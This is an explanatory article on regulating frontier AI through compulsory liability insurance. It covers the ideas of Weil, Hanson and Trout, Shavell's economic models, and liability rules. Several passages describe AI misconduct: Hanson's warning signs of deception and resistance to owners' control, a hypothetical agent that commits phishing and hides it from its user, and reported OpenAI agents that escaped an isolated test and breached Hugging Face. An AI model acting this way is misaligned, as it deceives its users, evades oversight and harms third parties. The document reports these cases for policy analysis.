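# Licensing frontier AI through required liability insurance

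## What is licensing by required insurance?

Licensing by required insurance is a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer could operate only if it carried liability insurance, or held equivalent funds, up to an amount the government sets based on the worst harm its systems could plausibly do. Insurers would examine the developer's safety and set the price, because they would pay for the damage. No official would decide whether a model is safe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has done the most to develop the idea, focusing mainly on United States law.

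Weil described the steps in an April 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A regulator estimates the worst harm that a system could do if deployed and converts that estimate into an amount of required insurance coverage. The developer then has to persuade an insurer to provide that coverage. Weil expected insurers to rely on safety evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Based on the results, each insurer either declines or offers a policy with a premium and, usually, conditions. If the developer finds a policy it can afford, it deploys the system. Otherwise it must hold the system back, but it can return later with a safer system or better evidence.

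Weil reasons that a system should go ahead when its expected benefits to society exceed its expected costs. He called a developer's willingness to buy insurance against the worst outcomes a "pretty good proxy" for that, and trusted it more than a government's decision to approve or reject the system. The proxy is incomplete because a developer's revenue doesn't include the good its system does for people who never pay for it. Weil would make up the difference by subsidizing the beneficial work, without changing the price of risk.

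### The vocabulary, from car insurance

Compulsory car insurance is the usual model for the scheme. A driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian is liable, meaning a court can order the driver to pay damages. Under a liability insurance policy, an insurer agrees to pay those damages on the driver's behalf. The policy doesn't cover damage to the driver's own car. The premium is the price of the policy. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, so a driver who owes $250,000 and has a limit of $100,000 must pay the other $150,000. In underwriting, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. A car insurer considers things like the driver's record, the vehicle and the yearly mileage.

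Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance (Weil 2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The state sets a minimum amount and checks that owners have it, while insurers judge which drivers are likely to crash. The requirement protects victims from drivers who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. It can also change how people drive, because car insurers commonly give advice on safer driving and cut premiums for it (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues 2024, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*).

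Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone who no longer pays for accidents has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use against it. Insurers leave part of each loss with the policyholder through a deductible, price each policyholder individually, monitor behaviour, and refuse cover to those who will not follow certain practices.

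The same terms apply to AI, but the sums are larger. Suppose a regulator requires $10 billion of coverage, which Weil understood in 2024 to be roughly the limit of the largest existing policies. If an insurer puts the chance of a total loss in the coming year at one in a thousand, its expected loss is $10 million. The premium has to be higher than that to cover expenses, the cost of keeping capital in reserve and the insurer's uncertainty about its own estimate. If the insurer puts the chance at one in fifty, the expected loss is $200 million. The developer would thus pay for its risk before any harm occurred. However, an insurer of frontier AI would have to estimate that risk with only a handful of customers and no past catastrophe to learn from, whereas a car insurer can use the claims of millions of drivers.

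### Where the idea came from

The idea of testing software before insuring it predates today's AI industry. In *Liability for Distributed AI*, Karnow (1996) proposed a "Turing Registry" for software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf across computer networks. Developers would submit agents for certification, and the registry would quote a premium that rose with an agent's intelligence, on the theory that a program that could handle more kinds of situations could go wrong in more ways. An agent able to reach power grids or nuclear plant controllers would be very expensive to certify. The registry would mark certified agents with an encrypted warranty and pay for damage involving them, regardless of fault. But the scheme was voluntary. It relied on airlines, hotels and other sites to turn away uncertified agents, and no government set the amount of coverage.

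The idea of making insurance compulsory came from other sources. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) discussed gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. One of its two options was to hold researchers liable for any resulting damage and require them to buy liability insurance as part of their grant. In October 2020 the European Parliament (2020) called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, citing the European Union's motor insurance rules as the precedent. Its resolution tied the cover to the compensation that a proposed regulation would set, not to the worst plausible harm. Members also worried that uncertainty about the risks could make premiums high enough to obstruct research.

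These proposals stood somewhat apart from the main legal debate. Lior (2022) wrote in *Insuring AI* that discussion of AI liability had so far concentrated on which liability rules should apply.

The closest forerunner of Weil's scheme is a short blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, took up the scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. For every such disaster, he reasoned, there ought to be many near misses that do limited harm, and heavy damages for those would give developers a reason to avoid the disaster as well. He proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, and damages calculated by a formula:

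D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is what the developer owes, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed addition greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and resistance to the owners' control. With M at $1 million and F at 2, the developer would owe $88 million for a $10 million harm involving three of the signs. Because harm could exceed the wealth of those responsible, Hanson added that people at substantial risk of liability should have to hold insurance.

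Hanson had combined strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance before Weil's work appeared, and Weil's article cites Hanson's post. Hanson did not propose that a regulator set the coverage for each system, or present insurance as a form of licence. McCluskey (2023), in a reply also titled *Foom Liability*, came closer to that. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and he saw that insurers' reluctance could stop research altogether. He had at first classed the proposal as a near-total ban on human-level AI.

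On reflection McCluskey preferred this approach to a pause or a ban, though he did not have high hopes for it. He described what might happen if countries agreed on such liability and gave each scenario a rough probability. He gave a 10 percent chance to the outcome he hoped for, in which insurers at first want more than $10 billion to cover the most reputable laboratory. A year later they sell one policy for $5 billion, and six months after that they sell several for $3 billion. He gave 55 percent to a ban with loopholes, in which officials struggle to define which research is risky enough to need insurance and clever start-ups avoid the requirement, and 5 percent to a ban without loopholes. He says these are guesses, but the scenarios include two problems that later versions of the proposal share: deciding who must insure, and what happens if nobody will sell.

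Weil first treated insurance as a supporting measure. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, January 2024) mainly argues for a new use of punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. Courts would award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The article includes compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems among several further changes that would need legislation. By the April interview, Weil was presenting insurance as a companion to the licensing of AI models and as a substitute for the licence's yes-or-no decision.

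The terms became firmer in August 2024, when Weil (2024) replied to an argument that Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had made on the legal website Lawfare. They had argued that liability law should play a subsidiary part in governing frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil replied that insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities could address some of their concerns. A developer could buy a policy or self-insure by raising enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself. A developer that did neither could not deploy the model. Weil conceded that this was "a bit of a hybrid" between liability after the fact and regulation in advance. His framework still included the scaling requirement in February 2026, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman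 Klein Center's announcement of his talk at Harvard.

By July 2026, American legislators were considering independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers against safety goals. That month, Weil objected that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, who would have reason to be lenient. He proposed giving the certifiers' role to insurers. The government would set minimum coverage for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent. He argued that it could do both without judging which models are safe.

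The July essay also narrows the scheme. In the interview, the regulator was to base its figure on the worst harm a system could do. In the essay, the requirement covers what Weil calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for, and public oversight remains for extreme catastrophes. This change makes it more plausible that the government would need little expertise. Officials can set a minimum for the insurable layer partly by asking how much coverage insurers can sell, but to set a figure for the worst plausible harm, someone in government has to work out what a given model might do.

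### How the versions differ

A policy can cover one model or everything a developer does. The 2024 interview describes coverage for deploying a particular system, which would put a price on each release. In the July 2026 essay, policies cover developers and run from year to year, as commercial liability insurance generally does. The existing policy would cover ordinary model updates. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would require a new assessment by the insurer.

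The choice affects when the duty to insure begins. If it begins at release, the insurer has a finished model to test, but harm can come earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil treats the episode as a failure of containment, and a duty that began only at commercial release could miss such an accident. If the duty begins at training, as in the January 2024 article, the insurer has to set a price before the model exists, based on the capabilities its developer expects. A policy on the whole developer avoids part of this difficulty because coverage is already in place when training starts.

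Weil and Trout disagree about which harms the requirement should cover. Weil's 2026 version covers reasonably likely harms because, he argues, premiums provide little information about catastrophes too large for the insurer to pay for. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would limit a mandate to catastrophic risks and a few major developers. He argues that market pressure already gives companies some reason to prevent small accidents and harm to their own customers, so insurers can add most where that pressure is weak. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

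The proposals also differ on self-insurance. In 2024, Weil allowed it for a developer whose investors put up the money. McCluskey feared that it might leave rich companies unaffected by the requirement, and Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure. A developer that pledges its own capital can compensate victims up to the required amount, but no outsider with money at risk has examined its safety. That examination is much of what distinguishes required insurance from simply requiring a deposit.

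Finally, insurance can replace official approval or be required in addition to it. Weil proposes it as a replacement for the yes-or-no approval decision in his 2024 interview and for private certification in his 2026 essay, although he accepts other safety rules as long as they do not displace liability. The European Parliament wanted officials to classify a system's risk during its product safety assessment, so that no high-risk system could reach the market uninsured. Weil and the Parliament both cite car insurance as a precedent. It is an example of the second approach, because a driver needs a policy and must also pass a driving test.

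## Why would required insurance make a developer more careful?

The main economic argument for required insurance is that judgment-proof companies, which can't pay in full for the harm they cause, take too little care. The economist Steven Shavell set out the problem formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 just like one that leaves them owing $30,000, because liability beyond what they own gives them no further reason to be careful.

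### The judgment-proof model

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, H the harm an accident would do, and A the developer's assets. Spending more on care makes an accident less likely. Society bears the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)H

Under strict liability, the developer pays for care and for the harm it causes, but only up to its assets. It therefore minimises

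x + p(x) min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A developer that could pay for the whole harm would choose the level of care that is best for society. One with fewer assets would spend too little, and the poorer it was, the less it would spend.

In a hypothetical case, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, but the developer has only $10 billion to lose. By spending $300 million this year, it can cut the year's probability of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society would gain $1 billion for $300 million. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so it doesn't spend the $300 million.

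Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $50 billion of coverage, and an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The precaution also reduces the developer's own expected losses by about $85 million, because a $100 billion accident would exhaust the policy and then take whatever assets remained. The total saving of about $585 million exceeds the precaution's $300 million cost, so the developer pays for it. The incentive is still too weak, because the developer would refuse to pay for a precaution costing $800 million even though it would be worthwhile for society.

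The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily. It expects to lose $200 million to accidents without insurance, but with insurance it would pay a $1 billion premium and still expect to lose $180 million. Most of the premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about its average costs never buys insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm. This is why the law would have to require insurance.

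### When the premium ignores care

The result depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and lowering the premium in response. Suppose instead that the premium is $1 billion whatever the developer does. After paying it, the developer has $9 billion left to lose, so the precaution saves it only $90 million, compared with $100 million without insurance. If the precaution cost $95 million, an uninsured developer would buy it and an insured one would not. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls this premium-related moral hazard.

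Ordinary moral hazard is more serious, and arises when a policy is large enough to protect the company's own money. Shavell's 1986 example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on a nuclear plant, where a serious accident would cause about $1 billion in harm. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, better training doesn't reduce the premium, and the policy pays for any accident. Without the policy, the utility could lose its own $200 million. Shavell finds that when the law requires coverage for the full harm, injurers take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and none if they can't.

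He expected insurers to find it easier to verify equipment than behaviour. By the same reasoning, an insurer could confirm that an AI developer has access controls more easily than it could tell whether staff take warnings seriously. How much of a developer's care an insurer could observe is a practical question, but the model assumes an answer.

### Care and the level of activity

Even a premium that doesn't depend on how careful a developer is can improve the developer's decision about how much risky activity to take on. Economists distinguish how carefully someone does a risky thing from how much of it they do. A driver's caution on each mile is care, and the number of miles driven is the level of activity. For an AI developer, testing and containment are care, while the number of large training runs and the breadth of deployment are activity.

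Suppose the developer's project in the invented case would earn $800 million before accident costs and have no other benefit. The project isn't worth doing, since even with the precaution it would cost society $1.3 billion in safety spending and expected harm. An uninsured developer goes ahead anyway because it expects to lose only $200 million to accidents. With $50 billion of coverage and a fixed $1 billion premium, its expected costs rise to $1.18 billion, so it drops the project.

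Insurance discourages excess activity only if the premium rises with activity. Under a yearly policy covering the whole developer, that depends on the reassessments Weil would require for major changes. Safety rules have a similar gap because, as Shavell points out, a company that obeys them pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it still has too much reason to engage in the activity.

### Insurance or a minimum level of assets?

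A government could instead require developers to have a certain amount of money. In Shavell's 2005 model comparing the two approaches, a minimum asset rule works by keeping out those with the fewest assets. It doesn't change the behaviour of anyone who qualifies, and it excludes some who ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage but might have an expected cost of only $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out owners who could easily pay the $100,000. The best asset minimum is therefore lower than the full harm an accident could cause.

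In one model of required insurance, a party's coverage plus its assets after paying the premium must reach a required amount. If insurers can observe how careful the party is, the best version of this rule always does better than the best minimum asset requirement. It leads parties to take more care, and it lets them operate if they can afford the premium, even if they couldn't pay for an accident themselves.

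Two of Shavell's examples show that either an asset minimum or required insurance may be the better rule when insurers can't observe care. In one, an accident does 100 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening whatever anyone does. Some people gain 15 from the activity and others gain 5, so only the first group should take part. An asset minimum of 50 keeps out those who gain 5, but it also keeps out people who would gain 15 and have assets between 10 and 50. Requiring 100 units of insurance lets these people take part, and its cost deters those who gain 5.

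In the other example, spending 2.49 on a precaution cuts the chance of a 100-unit harm from 15 to 10 percent. Half the people have assets of 20 and half have 50, and nobody gains more than 13 from the activity. The precaution reduces the expected losses of people with 50 at stake by 2.5, which is just enough for them to take it. People with 20 don't take it, and an asset minimum of 50 keeps them out. An insurance requirement would have to exceed 86.66 to make the activity too expensive for them, but at that level the richer people have to buy insurance too. The premium leaves them with less than 46.34 to lose, so the precaution saves them less than 2.32 and they stop taking it.

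Shavell modelled individuals and then considered how companies differ. A company can borrow against its future profits to pay a premium, so the requirement is less likely to stop a worthwhile business. He concluded that full compulsory coverage is desirable for companies that endanger outsiders, provided insurers can observe their care. If insurers can't, requiring a developer to hold its own capital may work better. He saw little reason for either rule where the victims are the company's own customers, who can consider the danger before they buy.

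### Can the leading developers pay?

In the model, insurance has a role when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. To test whether that describes frontier developers, Trout used figures from mid-2025 to ask if they could pay a sudden $20 billion claim, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought such a claim could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, including Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but was losing billions a year, so whether it could pay would depend on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

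Anthropic's position has changed the most since then. Trout recorded a valuation of about $60 billion and thought $20 billion might be too much for the company, although it was more likely than the smaller start-ups to be able to raise it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. Its IPO in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders were selling less than 3 percent of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the sale. These figures suggest it has roughly $200 billion.

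Victims might not receive all of that. Anthropic had about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a catastrophe destroyed its business, suppliers would claim money alongside victims. It also couldn't pay large damages from current profits, because it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Its flotation valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), but that value rests on expected future profits and could collapse after a disaster. Shareholders would bear that loss, which gives them a reason for caution that Shavell's model leaves out because it treats a firm's assets as fixed.

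A rich parent company helps only if victims can reach its money. When a company builds models itself, all its assets are at stake. When it uses a subsidiary, the parent normally risks only what it has invested, unless a court disregards their legal separation or a law makes the parent liable. A rich investor in an independent developer also normally risks only its shares. Shavell treats extending liability to a holding company as an alternative to required insurance. It works in much the same way, because a parent that must pay has reason to supervise its subsidiary.

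In the invented case, the amount a developer saves by taking the $300 million precaution depends heavily on how much it can pay. The table compares a developer that has $10 billion with one that has $200 billion, when an accident would do $100 billion of harm.

| Developer's assets | No insurance | $50 billion policy, premium tracks care | $50 billion policy, fixed premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $585 million | $90 million |
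| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The richer developer would take the precaution without insurance. Insurance leaves its incentive unchanged if the premium depends on how careful it is, but halves that incentive if the premium is fixed. According to Trout, Weil would reduce the risk of weakening the incentive by having the policy pay only after the company's own assets run out.

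For still larger harms, the richer developer is judgment-proof too. If an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only about $2 billion to a developer with $200 billion. Adding $50 billion of coverage raises the developer's saving from the precaution by only about $500 million. For companies this rich, requiring as much coverage as insurers can now supply does little to fix the problem Shavell identified.

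Trout reached a similar conclusion about the large companies, which he said surprised him. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gave developers' inability to pay as the first reason for compulsory insurance. But by December 2025, Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition about two executives, but Anthropic's finances have since made the conclusion more plausible.

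### Other reasons developers take too little care

Trout instead proposes listing everything that distorts a company's safety decisions and then asking which distortions an insurer could correct. Insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard their coverage creates. If companies already took the right amount of care, insurers could not improve on it.

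Even a developer that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may take too little care if it underestimates the risk. Suppose the developer with $200 billion believes that the precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, when the true figures are 2 percent and 1 percent. It values the precaution at $100 million, so it won't pay the $300 million price. If it must carry a $50 billion policy priced on the true figures, the precaution cuts its premium by $500 million, so it pays for the precaution even though it still thinks the insurer overestimates the risk.

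Developers may be this optimistic because people, including managers, often treat very small probabilities as zero, according to research Trout cites. Competition may make this worse, because the developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Trout expects insurers to be more sober, because they work with statistics, they tend to charge more when a risk is uncertain, and regulators make them plan for rare losses. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. But the premium corrects a developer's error only if the insurer's estimate is better. An insurer with no record of AI catastrophes to work from may also be wrong, and insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers.

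A developer pays for safety research in advance, and competitors can often copy the results, so each company does less of it than would be best for all of them. Similarly, each does too little to protect the industry's reputation, which one careless developer could ruin for everyone. An insurer that covered most of the industry would benefit from any research that reduced accidents, whichever developer used it. Trout thinks such an insurer might fund research on testing for dangerous capabilities or controlling untrustworthy AI agents. He doesn't expect it to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products.

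Developers may also expect the government to rescue them or to help their victims. Trout thinks this expectation is growing as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. Premiums would make developers pay in advance for some of the cost that taxpayers would otherwise bear, though only up to the policy limit. Trout is unsure how much the expectation of government help distorts developers' incentives. He looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little lasting public subsidy, and an AI disaster might bring harsh regulation instead of a bailout.

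The race for market share may be the hardest distortion to correct. Developers have a commercial reason to stop their models from making things up, because customers notice. Preventing rare catastrophes doesn't win customers in the same way, and it takes money and time that could go into more capable models. Trout pointed to reports that companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. The pressure was still evident in October 2026. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, and that it would not slow frontier development on its own.

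An accurate premium wouldn't do much to change how a developer weighs safety against speed. Trout reasons that a company which already considers its expected liability would face the same trade-off after insuring, because the premium only replaces one expected cost with another. If winning the race is worth enough, the company will pay the higher premium and carry on. Insurers can do more by setting conditions, since they have no stake in which of their customers wins. For example, they might refuse to cover any developer that skips certain tests, which would set a minimum standard for all of them. If insurance were required, a developer that rejected the conditions would have to find another insurer or stop operating, whereas under a voluntary system it could go uninsured.

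## What must developers be liable for?

An insurer gains from imposing safety conditions only if they save it money, and a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If courts wouldn't make a developer pay for a harm, the insurer loses nothing when that harm occurs, so it has no reason to charge for the risk or reduce it. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written by experts advising California on frontier AI, suggested that incentives to insure might lead companies to put more weight on public safety. In comments on the draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that, for this reason, insurance would do so only alongside liability, and that making insurance compulsory wouldn't solve the problem.

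Liability could be missing in several ways. Existing law may have gaps, or victims may rarely sue. Federal law may override state law. A legislature may also create a safe harbour, which protects companies from lawsuits if they take certain steps. Suppose a state requires $10 billion of coverage but shields any developer that publishes its safety tests. The insurer would check that its customer had published the tests, but would have little reason to care about the results.

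### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, calls negligence the only clearly available route to damages under current American law, and he expects judges to apply it narrowly. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that had done the usual testing would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around its safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

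Strict liability already applies to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. If the best available practice isn't good enough, a developer could meet a rule that requires only best practice and still release an unsafe model.

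The liability rule affects how much an insurer gains from a safer customer. The invented developer from earlier, with $10 billion in assets and a $50 billion policy, can spend $300 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, this precaution reduces the insurer's expected payout from $1 billion to $500 million. Under negligence, victims would have to prove carelessness. Suppose they have only a 10 percent chance of doing so, whether or not the developer takes the precaution, because no other developer takes it. The expected payout then falls from $100 million to $50 million. With a saving of only $50 million, the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution and would have little reason to insist on it.

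Negligence works better when courts know which precautions are worthwhile. If a court would find the developer careless for omitting the $300 million precaution, the developer could avoid liability by paying for it. An insurer's safety requirements might help courts decide what to expect of developers. But a practice that most of the industry has adopted is also evidence of what reasonable care requires, so an insurer that spreads a new practice makes customers who are slow to adopt it easier to sue. Negligence also has the gap that Shavell found in safety rules, so a careful developer's premium would give it little reason to limit risky activity.

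### Should the law cap liability?

Trout's 2024 proposal would reserve strict liability for what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer would be liable to third parties, but could argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage afterwards.

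Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from a business that used its model. This would reduce litigation and help insurers. Otherwise, one accident could lead to claims against the developer, its suppliers and many of its customers, and an insurer that had sold policies to several of them would need capital to cover them all. If only the developer can be liable, the insurer can commit more of its capital to the developer's policy. Trout chooses the developer because research he cites finds that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when a system acts with little supervision. But a careless business customer would owe nothing for a catastrophe it had helped to cause.

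Trout would cap the developer's liability too. He reasons that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than there is now. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He gives $200 billion as an example of a high cap, and doubts that liability much beyond that would make developers more careful. He thinks it would only make them do less.

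That figure is no longer well above what the richest developers, such as Alphabet and Anthropic, own. The cap would reduce the amount at stake for any company that owns more than the cap, which is the opposite of what Trout intended.

Weil objects to caps in principle. Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear plants. Weil thinks such a limit makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, the developer has to care about harm above the cap as well. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can require it, but could not write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

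Trout and Weil disagree mainly about whether it would be bad for developers to do less. Trout wants to keep premiums affordable because AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay for it. Weil thinks a developer may sometimes need to hold a model back until safety techniques improve, and that the prospect of unlimited damages would give it a reason to do so. Neither offers evidence of how companies respond to liability on this scale. For a developer with only $10 billion, the dispute hardly matters, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid under either rule.

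### Criminal users and open weights

When a criminal uses a model to hurt someone, the criminal is liable but often can't pay or can't be found. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. Under negligence, victims would have to show that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard. Under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, they could recover from the developer if the misuse was foreseeable and arose from what makes the model dangerous.

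Congress took the opposite approach to guns in a 2005 law that protects gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes that other people commit with their products. Weil sees a reasonable distinction between guns and AI, because AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

The distinction is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a somewhat modified copy of its model. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and in an unforeseeable way. Removing safeguards is quite foreseeable, so the developer would probably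 remain liable. The developer can't recall or repair the copies, so an insurer would be pricing a risk that could last well beyond the policy year.

Some effects of openness are too indirect to support a legal claim. Weil gives the example of a company whose published model and research help its competitors catch up, which pushes the leading laboratories to rush out products carelessly. If one of those products injures someone, the victim can't sue the company that published the model and research, and no insurer would charge that company for the added danger.

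### When several companies are involved

An AI agent can also do harm that nobody intended. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides this from the user. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may not be able to name a precaution the developer should have taken, so they may receive no compensation.

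Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, was meant to close this gap. Victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort (a wrong for which courts award damages) if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For those, courts would presume that the AI system had the mental state they would infer in a person who behaved the same way, unless the developer rebutted that presumption.

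This rule is narrower than strict liability for all harm. It would be harder to insure against than Trout's exclusive liability, because the developer's insurer would have to predict how often courts would decide that a user should have foreseen the harm.

Other proposals would let victims claim from more than one company. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would allow courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) jointly and severally liable. A victim can then normally collect the full amount from any company that can pay, and that company has to recover the others' shares. If the law requires only developers to insure, victims will often pursue the developer's policy first, so part of the developer's premium would pay for other companies' carelessness. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would also steer claims toward developers.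 A deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

Companies also divide these costs by contract. Weil and Arnold would give developers and their customers wide freedom to do so, except when the victim is a third party. The Future of Life Institute objects that frontier developers use such contracts to pass liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. Its bill would void those contracts. Without such a rule, a developer could meet an insurance requirement while its customers carried much of the risk.

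### Harm that is hard to trace

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that a particular system caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect this to be feasible in general, unlike for climate change, where emissions from everywhere mix together. An attack by AI agents may leave records that lead back to one company, but malicious code that a criminal wrote with help from one of several models may not. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that people who suffer discrimination by an AI system may struggle to prove that the system was responsible, or even to learn that one was involved.

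Some harms give nobody a legal claim. Weil writes that no individual could bring a tort suit if AI systems spread disinformation or interfered in an election. Required insurance would not put a price on these risks, however high the required coverage. Weil doubts that they are large, but he accepts that they need other policies.

Liability also leaves a gap for governments, which are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent to them. Even if they did consent, Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages, so liability would do little if a government took over the leading laboratories. Foreign developers are easier to deal with. Weil points out that victims may be unable to collect from a company with few assets in their country. If the company had to buy a policy from a local insurer before selling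 there, that insurer could pay them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face reported that they accessed five customer datasets and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so this case doesn't raise the question of dividing blame with a deployer.

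Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. The main US hacking law would be of limited use because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this as a general problem with the law. Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses.

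The dispute between California and OpenAI shows how that argument might go. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. In a negligence case, this response could help either side. If every laboratory has the same trouble, OpenAI may have met the ordinary standard of its industry, but it can hardly argue that the danger was unknown. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

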